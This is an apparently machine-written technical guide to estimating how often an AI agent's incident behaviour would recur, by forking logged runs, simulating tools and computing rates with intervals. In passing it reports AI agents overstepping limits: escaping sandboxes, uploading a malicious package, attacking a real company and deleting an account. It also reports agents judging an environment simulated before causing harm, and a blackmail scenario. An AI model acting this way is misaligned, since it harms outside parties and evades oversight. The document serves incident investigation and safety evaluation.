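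Returning a generic error is worse because it gives the agent false information about its environment. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so the errors could cause the behavior under study.

A close match may be good enough for some calls. *Firefly* (2026) describes a system that answers agents' calls from a store of real outputs. If it finds no exact match, it retrieves the most similar calls, and a language model checks whether any of them means the same thing, as when two searches differ only in using the singular or plural of a word. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. Approximate matching works well for searches but would be dangerous for deletions, because filenames that differ by one character can refer to different files.

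Zheng and colleagues propose a stricter rule for actions with outside effects. A language model compares the new call with the recorded one and ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps and reference numbers. If the amount and recipient of a payment match, the agent gets the old receipt and no money moves. If they differ, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly opens a new branch. Zheng and colleagues had not built this system when they published the proposal, and they warn that the language model could misclassify calls.

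Records are likely to be least useful for branches that depart most from the original run. In *Firefly*, two thirds of calls in failed runs differed substantially from the reference solution, while three quarters of calls in successful runs matched it exactly. To continue a branch that makes new calls, the investigator needs working tools or a simulator.

### Tool simulators

A tool simulator can answer any tool call by reading the agent's request and generating what the tool would probably have returned. Each answer requires another model call, so a hundred shop branches of 20 actions each could need 2,000 simulated outputs on top of the agent's own 2,000 actions.

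*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) summarizes a large test of this approach. OpenAI wanted to know how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent for its own employees before they started using it. Williams and colleagues sampled about 120,000 runs in which employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, drawing uniformly from the internal traffic for which they had the full state of the code. They removed GPT-5.4's final turn from each conversation and had GPT-5.5 produce a new one. Such a run can include hundreds of tool calls, and GPT-5.4 simulated their outputs.

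One of the simulator's four aids was access to the original turn, which let it repeat the real output for an identical call and adapt it for a similar one. It could also reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection. This access becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old one's.

The simulator also had a copy of the codebase from the time of the conversation, including files that version control did not track. If a command needed no network access or other outside state, the simulator could run it on this copy and return the real result. For other tools, it could search a database of calls and responses from other conversations to see what their outputs usually looked like. The simulator, but not the agent, also had read-only access to network services, which it could use to find out what a request would have returned. But a live lookup returns today's content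 and sends the query to an outside service.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues used another system based on GPT-5.4 as a discriminator. They gave it the beginning of a conversation and two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulation won whenever the discriminator picked wrongly, which would happen 50% of the time if it could not tell the endings apart.

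The simulation won 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Each aid that the researchers tested separately improved the result, and the gains appeared to add up. The researchers refined the instructions for both the simulator and the discriminator over eight rounds, so the result was not simply due to a weak discriminator. The task was harder than simulating tools alone because GPT-5.4 wrote the real endings and GPT-5.5 wrote the new ones, so any difference in style could have revealed which ending was simulated.

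A win rate near 50% still doesn't show that the outputs were correct. A simulated folder listing can look normal but give the wrong date for a file. In the shop, a date showing that someone edited the older spreadsheet yesterday might stop the agent from deleting it. The simulator can also do well on routine coding and badly in the rare situations that lead to incidents, without this being visible in the average. A better discriminator might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

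OpenAI had GPT-5.4 continue its own earlier conversations with simulated tools, then compared the rates of misaligned behavior with those in the real traffic. The rates were close, with differences roughly within the margin of error. This direct comparison is better evidence for estimating rates, but it covers broad categories of behavior across many conversations, so it provides little evidence about any one unusual run. In OpenAI's separate forecasts for ChatGPT, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the resampling setup and the real one.

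An investigator can test a simulator on the incident's own log by hiding a recorded output, having the simulator predict it, and comparing the prediction with the record. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) includes a guide for scoring such comparisons on format, checkable facts, and consistency with earlier steps. The simulator should start with the information the real tool had, or errors caused by missing records will look like poor simulation. *MCP-Persona* (2026) works out the state before each real call and loads it into the simulated tool.

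Long branches are harder to simulate because each output has to agree with all the earlier ones. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict the results of programs less accurately as the number of connected changes grows. If a simulator gets each output right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of making no errors over 20 calls and a 37% chance over 100. Many errors will be harmless, but one about who uses a file could determine the branch's outcome.

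*Gecko* (2026) measured how simulating tools affects judgments of whether an agent completed its task. A language model recognized 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools, which the system is designed to keep consistent from call to call. It recognized 87.5% of failures in both cases.

Anthropic also used a Claude model to simulate tool responses when it continued its incident transcripts for more than one action. It warns that these responses could not perfectly reproduce the original environments and may have made the models behave unrepresentatively.

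### Choosing an answer for each call

The investigator doesn't have to use one method for a whole branch. OpenAI's simulator already combined all three, since it could repeat recorded outputs and run commands on a restored copy of the code. A sensible rule is to use the most faithful source that can answer each call safely:

1. If the snapshot contains everything the call reads or changes, run the tool there.
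2. If the call only reads something outside the snapshot, return the recorded output of an identical call, unless the branch has done something that would change it.
3. If the call would change something outside, send it to an outbox or a stand-in service.
4. Use a simulator for the remaining calls, and give it the log and the snapshot.
5. If the behavior depends on a fact that nobody can recover, stop the branch and count it as undecided, or run separate sets of branches for each plausible answer.

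The table applies this to the shop.

| Call | Source of the answer | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List the stock folder | Snapshot | May miss changes since the last save |
| Delete a spreadsheet | Snapshot | The supplier never notices or complains |
| Repeat a logged web search | Recorded response | Works only for the same search |
| Search for something new | Simulator | May invent results |
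| Pay an invoice | Stand-in payment service | May accept a payment the bank would refuse |
| Ask the supplier if a file is in use | Outbox, then separate sets for "yes" and "no" | Nobody knows which reply was more likely |

The investigator should also log which source answered each call and compare results across sources. Suppose that, of 100 branches, 60 use only the snapshot and recorded responses, and 42 of those (70%) delete the spreadsheet. The other 40 need the simulator, and only 12 of those (30%) delete it. The simulator may have discouraged the deletion, for instance by returning a made-up warning. But agents that look for more information before acting may be both more careful and more likely to make calls that need a simulator. Rerunning those 40 branches from their first simulated call, with a different simulator or different plausible answers, would help separate the two explanations.

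## Why a branch does not reproduce the original conditions exactly

Even with a complete log and a good snapshot, a branch of the shop run will rarely repeat the original word for word, and it doesn't need to. A perfect repetition would delete the spreadsheet every time, so the owner would learn no more from a hundred of them than from the transcript. Branches can be used to estimate a recurrence rate only if every continuation that was possible at the fork point is about as likely in the branch as it was in the field run.

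Fidelity, meaning how closely a branch's conditions match the original ones, therefore matters only where it affects those probabilities. Differences that shift individual branches in random directions average out over a hundred branches, but running more branches does not remove the error from differences that shift every branch the same way.

### Identical requests, different answers

Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature 0, where the model makes no random draws. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth, where 992 gave the birthplace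 as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Because of rounding, a model can compute different numbers in a branch than in the original run, even from the same input. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the first step drops the 0.1, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order varies because a server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, and splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The answer to one user's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The varying order is often blamed on the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing at unpredictable times, but one matrix multiplication repeated a thousand times on such a chip gave results identical to the last bit.

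A change in server load usually affects only the last digits of a token's score. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is selected, and every later token then follows from a different context. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the server load changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school math problems.

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. Two popular programs for running open models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer this, though SGLang leaves it off by default and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. With a fixed seed, both can also repeat outputs sampled above temperature 0. An investigator who gives each of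 a hundred branches its own seed gets a hundred fair draws and can later regenerate the model's outputs in any branch. Giving them all the same seed would defeat the purpose, because branches that received identical tool outputs would then be identical.

The option for repeatable output slows the model down. Xin and colleagues measured 1.6 to 6.3 times the usual time per token for SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times for vLLM, because both use only one conservative kernel for each operation. Their own system keeps the fast kernels and fixes in advance the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen, which reduces the time per token to 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output forces its whole batch through the slower, conservative kernels, which cut the server's throughput by 56% in its test.

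None of these systems can reproduce a field run that didn't use them, because nobody logged who else was using the server. The hardware would also have to match, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses change with the number and version of the chips that run the model.

### Noise and shifts

This loss is mostly harmless when estimating a recurrence rate. Rounding errors are unrelated to whether a token leads toward deleting a file, so they push some branches toward deletion and others away from it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much repeated runs vary. Agents built on three open models attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times in each of twelve setups, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved varied between repeats with a standard deviation of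 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation, and in some setups the variation increased.

Changing the temperature can affect how well an agent performs as well as how random its runs are. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An investigator who chose temperature 0 to remove randomness would have measured an agent that performed worse. A second model, Devstral 2, showed no significant difference, but its recommended temperature is 0.2, so its temperature changed much less.

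Temperature 0 also makes a rate hard to interpret. If the original agent sampled at temperature 1 and had a 30% chance of choosing deletion, nearly all branches at temperature 0 will make the same choice, either to delete or not, depending on which option has the highest score. Any remaining variation comes from rounding differences that break near-ties, and these differences depend partly on server traffic.

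A different model version can shift the rate much further. When Anthropic resampled one action from the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its malicious package, Mythos 5 did not go ahead with the upload in about 23% of samples, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did not in any of them. System prompts and serving software can also affect the rate. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the fidelity error in their ChatGPT forecasts came from a difference, since fixed, between their sampling pipeline and the one in production. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during those weeks complicate the comparison. A branch should therefore use the system prompt from the day of the field run, because the prompt can change during a model's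 deployment.

### How soon repeated runs separate

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task typically first differ within the first 1% of the run. For the DeepSWE-preview agent in the simpler of their two agent programs, the median first differing token was the 5th at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, an agent had to change how a web framework splits lists into pages. The two runs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file that it assumed was the right one, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded. With only two runs, it's impossible to know how much the wording contributed to the different outcomes,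 since later chance events could also have contributed.

Forking removes the differences that arise before the fork point, but new ones start to arise right after it. It is normal for a branch to depart from the original transcript within a sentence, and this isn't a sign of poor fidelity. Early separation also doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Mehta found that agreement between runs at the second step was barely better than chance at predicting whether a model's most common answer would be correct.

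Early separation also means that branches soon need responses the log doesn't contain. In Mehta's tests, two runs of the same task with Llama took the same action 38% of the time at the first step and 13% at the third. With Claude, two runs still took the same action 74% of the time at the second step. All these measurements start at the beginning of short or medium-length tasks. Neither agent program in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues used compaction, so the effect of a freshly sampled summary midway through a long run remains unmeasured.

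### What the environment might have done

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists outside services among the main sources of randomness in agent tests, along with the model's sampling and the scoring of results. Separating what was already determined at the fork point from what could still vary helps in deciding what a branch should get from such a service.

Every branch should see the supplier's website as it was at the fork point, rather than as it is today. Accounts that the original agent used up after that point should also be restored to their earlier state. If the agent redeemed a discount code after the fork point, for example, the code should still be valid when the branches begin, but the live shop would now reject it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 made a more drastic change by deleting a user's account at a real company. A branch with access to that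 company's site would not have found the account.

Other agents may also have changed the environment before the fork point. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same evaluation, and all four attacked the same company. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model found users with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. The runs had the same instructions, but what each one found on the site depended partly on what others had already done there.

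Timing is harder to restore because it partly depends on systems outside the agent's machine. In another of the incidents, the target computer was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while an internal research model was still working on it. The model searched for the missing target and ended up on the public internet. If an investigator forked that run before the shutdown and gave each branch a target that stayed up, the branches would probably never begin that search. Restarting the 24 hours at the fork point would delay the search. Even fractions of a second can matter. The same model treated a 0.155-second reply as too fast for a real connection, and therefore as evidence that the internet around it was simulated.

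Service failures and people's replies after the fork point were not yet determined at the fork, so they can differ between branches. If the shop's payment service times out on 2% of requests, about 2% of the corresponding requests in the branches should also time out, even if the original agent hit a timeout. Reproducing the recorded timeout in every branch would make a rare event happen every time.

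### The supplier who didn't reply

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the shop example is slightly different, and after finding the two spreadsheets the agent emails the supplier to ask whether anyone still uses the older one. It waits an hour, gets no reply and deletes the file. The investigator later forks the run from the point just after the email.

Suppose this supplier replies within an hour in 30% of cases. If a reply arrives, the agent still deletes the file 10% of the time, perhaps because it misreads the answer. Without a reply, it deletes the file 60% of the time. The true recurrence rate is

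0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.03 + 0.42 = 45%.

If the investigator replays the recorded inbox, no branch gets a reply, and the estimated rate is 60%. Running ten thousand branches instead of a hundred would make that estimate more precise but would not correct for the missing replies.

In general, let *h* be the prefix together with the state of the environment at the fork point, *B* the behavior, and *e* one way the environment might respond. Then

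P(*B* | *h*) = Σₑ P(*e* | *h*) · P(*B* | *h*, *e*).

The recurrence rate is an average over every response the environment might have given, weighted by its probability. A frozen replay uses only the logged response, so it measures P(*B* | *h*, *e*) for that one value of *e*. In a longer branch, *e* is a series of responses, and the probability of each depends on what the agent has done by then. The supplier can't answer an email that the agent never sent in that branch, so the investigator has to sample each response as the branch reaches it.

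Frozen replays of incidents also tend to overestimate how often the behavior occurs. In this example, 0.42 / 0.45, or 93%, of the runs that end in deletion had no reply, compared with 70% of all runs. An investigator who starts from a deletion will therefore usually have a record of the conditions that made deletion likely. The average frozen rate across such incidents would be 0.93 × 60% + 0.07 × 10%, or about 57%, compared with the true rate of 45%. For any set of responses, if *p* is the chance of the behavior under a given response, the average frozen rate across incidents is the mean of *p*² divided by the mean of *p*, which is never lower than the mean of *p* itself.

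The 60% is still correct as the rate at which the agent deletes the file when the supplier stays silent. It would also be the right recurrence rate if the supplier had left for a week's holiday before the fork point, because the supplier could not have replied. The investigator should state whether a replay measured the recurrence rate or only the rate when the supplier stays silent.

Often nobody knows the exact probability of a reply, *r*. The deletion rate in this example is 0.6 − 0.5*r*. If the inbox shows that the supplier answered 12 of the last 40 questions within an hour, 30% is a reasonable estimate of *r*. If the evidence only places *r* between 10% and 50%, the investigator can report a deletion rate between 35% and 55%.

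### When the model suspects a simulation

If a simulated supplier replies at three in the morning, within two seconds and in flawless prose, the agent could conclude that the supplier isn't real and act differently for the rest of the branch. An agent that suspects a test may become more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt, and it isn't obvious in advance which will happen.

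Anthropic's results point to the second possibility for its own models. After the incidents, it built simulated hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it reasoned that the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. Newer models also caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic says the messages from supposed humans may have revealed the simulation because a language model wrote them.

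These figures don't establish that the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation caused the harm. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 reached this belief through biased reasoning, as it had on the real internet. If the model adopts the belief to justify what it was going to do anyway, a more convincing simulation would lower the rate of harm less than the figures suggest.

Forked runs look less like tests than scenarios built from scratch do, because the prefix comes from real use. In OpenAI's resampled ChatGPT conversations, the model showed signs of suspecting an evaluation about as rarely as in real traffic. But that result covers only single responses. In a branch of fifty actions, the agent reads more and more simulated output, which it can compare with the real output in its prefix.

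### Checking fidelity

The investigator can begin by resampling the unchanged prefix at ordinary points in the run. Suppose they pick 50 actions without looking at what the agent did and draw 20 new versions of each. A grader then tries to pick out the recorded action from each shuffled set of 21. If the model, prompt and settings all match the original, the recorded action is one more draw from the same distribution, so the grader should find it about once in 21 attempts, or two or three times in all. Fifteen correct picks would reveal a mismatch. This applies the idea behind OpenAI's discriminator test to single actions, and no tools have to run.

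Requiring the model to reproduce its original probabilities exactly would be too strict. Xin and colleagues found that when the probabilities of a model's own earlier output were recomputed under a server's standard settings, only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens matched bit for bit.

The single-action check doesn't test the environment. To do that, the investigator can compare whole branches with untouched runs, as OpenAI did with its internal coding traffic. The shop owner could collect 200 earlier runs in which the agent tidied a folder, fork each one just before the tidying began, and compare how often the agent asks someone before deleting a file in the original runs and in the branches. If it asked in 40% of both, that would be reassuring, but with 200 of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. Smaller differences take far more data to detect. Bjarnason and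 colleagues calculate that finding a 2-point difference between two coding agents typically takes about nine full runs of the 500 tasks for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Running a separate set of branches for each possible reply also shows which details of the environment affect the agent's behavior. Other sets could change the delay before a reply or add a service failure. If the deletion rate barely changes when a detail is varied, the investigator can stop trying to recover that detail. If the rate changes from 10% to 60%, the overall rate depends on how often each condition occurs, and more evidence about that detail is worth collecting.

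When the investigator runs the model directly, fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels make branches easier to compare. Two branches with the same seed should then be identical up to the first tool output that the investigator changed. If they diverge earlier, something else differs between them, such as a timestamp in a file listing.

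## Choosing where to fork and what to count

Even when branches match the original conditions closely, the recurrence rate depends on where they start, how long they run and what counts as the same behavior. Two investigators who choose differently can get very different rates from one run, so a rate means little without all three choices. In symbols, the recurrence rate is

*r*(*t*, *k*, *B*) = P(*B* happens in actions *t* + 1 to *t* + *k* | *h*ₜ).

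Here *t* is the last action in the prefix, and *k* is the horizon, the number of actions a branch may run before the investigator scores it. *B* is the event, and *h*ₜ is the prefix plus the state of the environment. If *B* happens in *x* of *n* branches, the estimate is *x*/*n*.

### Fork point and horizon

Suppose the investigator forks the shop run at three points and draws 40 branches from each. Every branch runs until the agent finishes or reaches action 600, where the original run ended.

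| Fork after action | Branches that delete the spreadsheet | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 350 | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| 400 | 18 of 40 | 45% |

The agent, its instructions and the event are the same in each row. Even so, an owner would call the deletion typical after seeing only the last row, but very rare after seeing only the first.

Forking later in a run can give a lower rate. Anthropic let Claude Mythos 5 continue for five actions from each of two early points in the run that led to its malicious package. From action 58, the model acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in roughly 74–89% of branches, depending on the version of the prefix. From action 67, it did so in about 45%.

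The horizon can matter just as much. Suppose 2 of the 18 deletions in branches from action 400 come within 5 actions of the fork, and 11 come within 20. The rate is then 5% for a horizon of 5, 27.5% for a horizon of 20, and 45% for the rest of the run. If the grader records the action at which the event first happens, you can calculate the rate for every shorter horizon without running more branches.

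Estimating the rate over more actions than the branches covered requires an assumption about how the model's successive decisions are related. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking a real company, but when Anthropic resampled that moment, the model stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of branches. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further block of 10, it would stop within 100 actions in 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%, of branches. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues attacking for 10 actions might continue indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely.

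A short horizon also distorts comparisons between fork points. With a horizon of 20 actions, branches from action 350 would stop at action 370, probably before the agent had opened the stock folder. The measured rate would be close to zero, although the agent deletes the file in 15% of branches run to the end. It's better to run every branch to the end when comparing fork points.

If each branch gets only the actions the original run had left, later forks give the agent fewer actions, which can lower its success rate if it often runs out. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent from many points under this limit and measured how often the branches succeeded. About 31% of the branches ran out of actions. For ten runs, the researchers repeated the measurement with the full number of actions at every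 fork. The steepest drop in success stayed within three actions of its original position in six of those runs, and wherever it moved, it moved later in the run. With a weaker agent that ran out in 58% of branches, it moved later in all ten runs. A shortage of actions therefore caused some of the apparent decline in success.

### Reading the rate curve

Plotted against the fork point, the rates form a curve. When every branch runs to the same end, the rate at one point is the average of the possible rates one action later:

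*r*(*t*) = Σ P(next action and its output | *h*ₜ) · *r*(*t* + 1 after that action and output).

An increase along the recorded run therefore requires balancing decreases along other paths the agent could have taken. This is why an early fork makes the deletion look rare. From action 350, the agent still has to reach a position like the one at action 400. If a third of the branches get there, 45% of those delete the file, and no others do, the deletion rate from action 350 is 15%.

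A fork just before the deletion estimates only how likely the deletion is given everything that led up to it, and a fork after it gives 100% by definition. A fork at action 0 is an ordinary rerun of the task, so its branches should show the behavior as often as untouched runs do. Comparing the two rates therefore checks the whole setup. Shen and colleagues made this comparison for five of their runs and found no significant difference.

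The curve also shows when the run became committed to the deletion. In the shop example, the estimate rises by 15 percentage points between actions 200 and 350, by 30 between 350 and 400, and by 55 over the last 12 actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which tracks how models settle on an action while reasoning, includes a stricter measure of commitment, the point after which the probability of the eventual action stays above 80%. By that standard, the shop run was not committed at action 400, when more than half of the branches did not delete the file. If the rate at action 411 was 70%, as in the earlier example, the run became committed only when the agent deleted the file. A confirmation prompt before every deletion would then be early enough to change the outcome.

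Models sometimes waver even after they appear committed. In the same study, models that gave their eventual action a probability above 90% still switched preference at least once afterwards in 8.9% of cases. The study could also locate commitment only to the nearest point tested. Similarly, forks at 200, 350 and 400 show that the chance of deletion grew between 200 and 350, but not whether it grew gradually or because of one action.

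The change can be sudden or gradual. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss on a smoothed curve, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion. Studies of plain text also found both patterns. Bigelow and colleagues saw an answer flip at a single token. *Thought Branches* studied reasoning influenced by a misleading hint and found that the rate of the wrong answer usually climbed gradually over many sentences.

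The decisive action at a cliff often looks harmless. In one coding run, the agent searched for a file at its sixth action and turned to the wrong part of the program. Of the 32 branches forked before that action, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 forked after it did. Across the 47 runs, 81% of the decisive actions only read something, and in 35 runs the steepest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. If the shop run followed this pattern, the decisive action might be misreading a note at action 360 rather than any change the agent made to the files.

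But the exact action is hard to identify. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the action with the steepest drop only 28% of the time, and came within three actions of it 47% of the time. An investigator should therefore name a stretch of the run, such as actions 400 to 412, unless many more branches support a single action.

### Choosing a run because of how it ended

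As mentioned earlier, picking action 400 because of what happened at action 412 doesn't bias the estimate for that prefix. Chen and colleagues prove this in a short proposition. Treat the original run, *R*, and the chosen fork point as fixed, and let *f*(*b*) equal 1 if branch *b* contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. If each new branch follows the model's own probabilities from that prefix, every *f*(*b*) has an expected value of *r*, so

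E[(*f*(*b*₁) + … + *f*(*b*ₙ)) / *n* | *R*] = (*r* + … + *r*) / *n* = *r*.

Besides a correctly restored environment, the proof requires a definition of the event that was fixed before the first branch.

Counting the original run would add a guaranteed recurrence and raise the expected estimate by (1 − *r*)/(*n* + 1), where *r* is the true rate and *n* is the number of branches. At action 400, the estimate would rise only from 45% (18 of 40) to 46% (19 of 41). The error can be large for rare behavior. With a true rate of 1% and ten branches, the expected estimate would be 10%.

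Bias also returns if the investigator uses the same branches to choose the fork point and to report its rate. Suppose the true rate is 15% at each of ten points, and the investigator draws 40 branches from each. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 24% on average. Estimating the rate from a new set of branches at the chosen point removes this bias. Shen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added branches around the steepest drop in each curve. In 34 of the 47 curves, that drop then shrank enough that another became the steepest.

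Even an unbiased rate for this prefix doesn't carry over to runs that never reach a similar one.

### Ways to pick fork points

Forking just before the act produces the most recurrences per branch. This suits experiments on causes, where the investigator needs enough deletions to see whether a change reduces them. But the investigator learns little about how the agent got there, and the prefix may already contain steps toward the harm. Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in a branch partly because it is continuing what it was already doing.

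Forks at even intervals give the whole curve and don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. They can be expensive. Shen and colleagues used 331 branches per run on average, even though their procedure concentrates the effort where the rate changes:

1. Draw 8 branches at every fifth action up to action 50, and at every tenth after that.
2. Where two neighboring estimates differ by at least 25 percentage points, test the midpoint and keep halving the interval.
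3. Increase the total to 32 branches at each end of the steepest drop.

For the shop run, 8 branches each from the start and from every 50th action up to 400 would take 28,800 new actions, less than half as many as a hundred full reruns. The results can only suggest where to look more closely, because with 8 branches per point, a gap of 25 percentage points is a difference of two branches, which often arises by chance.

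A language model can also read the transcript and propose fork points. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) describe one they built at IBM, a "junction chooser" for testing customer service agents. It reads a complete conversation, including the tool calls, and picks the customer message that, if changed, would most change the agent's behavior. It returns the message's number and a brief reason. The system then restores the state just before that message, writes three alternative messages, and continues with the one least similar to the original.

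This is a good way to find failures, but its failure rate is not a recurrence rate, because the system deliberately chooses unusual customer messages and its branches therefore don't follow the probabilities of the original situation. Nakash and colleagues also tested the chooser alone, with the simulated customer continuing naturally. This version found 15.1 failures per 100,000 tokens the agent generated, compared with 13.6 for full reruns, but it found failures in slightly fewer tasks (75 rather than 78). An investigator who wants a recurrence rate could use this version.

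A model probably can't find the decisive moment by reading the log. Shen and colleagues asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, and the models identified the decisive action in only 7 of 188 answers. At 64 of the 95 marked actions the researchers tested closely, the chance of success did not drop. Two of the models also marked mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The junction chooser's task is different, but it also depends on guessing from text what the agent would have done otherwise.

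Many of the decision points a model proposes are also poor test cases. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model search logged runs for moments when an agent could have gone in either of two directions. Only 10.8% of its 4,657 proposals passed their filters, which were strict because the researchers wanted exam questions with a clearly better answer. Some of the rejected points could still be useful forks. A model's suggestions are best used as additions to a set of evenly spaced forks.

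Chen and colleagues instead use the model's own probabilities to choose where to fork, favoring places where the model was unsure of the next token or a stronger model disagreed with it. This worked better than random forks for training small models. Branches from these places are likely to diverge, but they may do so in ways unrelated to the event.

It is worth forking separately at compactions, because each one changes the model's whole context at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, on average, about one of an agent's three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents never violated a policy when they had the full context, but violated it in 30% of cases after one compaction. One model violated the policy in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when the policy was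 restored to the same summary.

An investigator can isolate this effect by restoring one environment state and sampling two sets of branches from it, one with the full context from just before the compaction and one with the summary. Min, Wu and colleagues did this at 590 compactions in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), with 4,640 branches of up to five actions each. The first action was blocked or failed about 11 percentage points more often in branches with the summary than in branches with the full context.

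In the shop run, this comparison would show how much it mattered that the summary at action 300 omitted the supplier's message. The branches with the full context need enough room to continue without compaction. Otherwise the program will soon write a new summary, which may or may not mention the message, and the comparison will show only whether the original summary was unusually bad.

### Defining the event

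"The agent does it again" can mean several things. For the 40 branches from action 400, the counts might be as follows.

| Event | Branches | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes this spreadsheet | 18 | 45% |
| Deletes any file shared with an outsider | 22 | 55% |
| Does irreversible harm to an outsider | 20 | 50% |

In 4 branches, the agent deletes a different shared file, which raises the count from 18 to 22. In 5 of those 22, the agent notices its mistake and restores the file from a backup, so the harm is reversible. In 3 other branches, the agent doesn't delete anything, but it emails customers' addresses to a stranger.

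The supplier wants to know whether this loss was likely, and the rate of the narrow event shows that. An owner deciding what the agent may do without approval needs the rate of one of the broader events. But a broad event may also be common in ordinary runs, so its rate in those runs should be reported for comparison.

The investigator should write down the definition of the event before drawing any branches. Someone who reads all 40 branches, notices three odd emails and widens the definition to include them has raised the estimated rate without any new evidence. If the branches suggest a better definition, the investigator can apply it to a new set of branches.

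Recording more than a yes or no for each branch makes it possible to report several events from the same set of branches. In *Thought Branches*, a grader sorted the responses to a blackmail scenario into six categories: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance. With the number of responses in each category, a reader who considers veiled threats to be blackmail can calculate a blackmail rate that includes them.

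Branches can also reach the same result in different ways. The shop agent might overwrite the older spreadsheet with the newer one, move it to a private folder, or persuade the owner to delete it. A grader that searches for a delete command would miss all three. It is usually better to define the event by its result, such as the supplier being unable to open the data when the branch ends. A program can check this in the restored copy of the folder. Failed attempts, such as a deletion that returns a permission error, should have a separate count, because the error may come from the branch's environment rather than from anything in the field run.

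The recurrence rate can depend heavily on how the event is defined. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers added a line to the prefix stating that a server was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never uploaded its package by the original route, but in 22% of branches it looked for a simulated place to upload it. The recurrence rate is zero if only an upload to the real repository counts, and 22% if looking for another way to publish the package also counts.

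## Estimating the rate and its uncertainty

In the shop example, 18 of 40 branches (45%) from action 400 deleted the spreadsheet. Another 40 branches from the same point might easily give 14 deletions or 22. A reported rate therefore needs an interval showing how much it could vary by chance alone.

### Intervals for the counts

If *r* is the true rate and the *n* branches are independent, the estimate *x*/*n* has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*. The commonly used interval, *x*/*n* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when counts are small. For 0 deletions in 40 branches, the interval has zero width, even though 40 branches without a deletion don't prove that the rate is zero.

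The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate for which the observed count would lie within *z* standard errors of its expected value. With *p̂* = *x*/*n*, its ends are

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. An investigator who always used this formula would capture the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Fork after action | Deletions | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
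|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| 350 | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7–29% |
| 400 | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |

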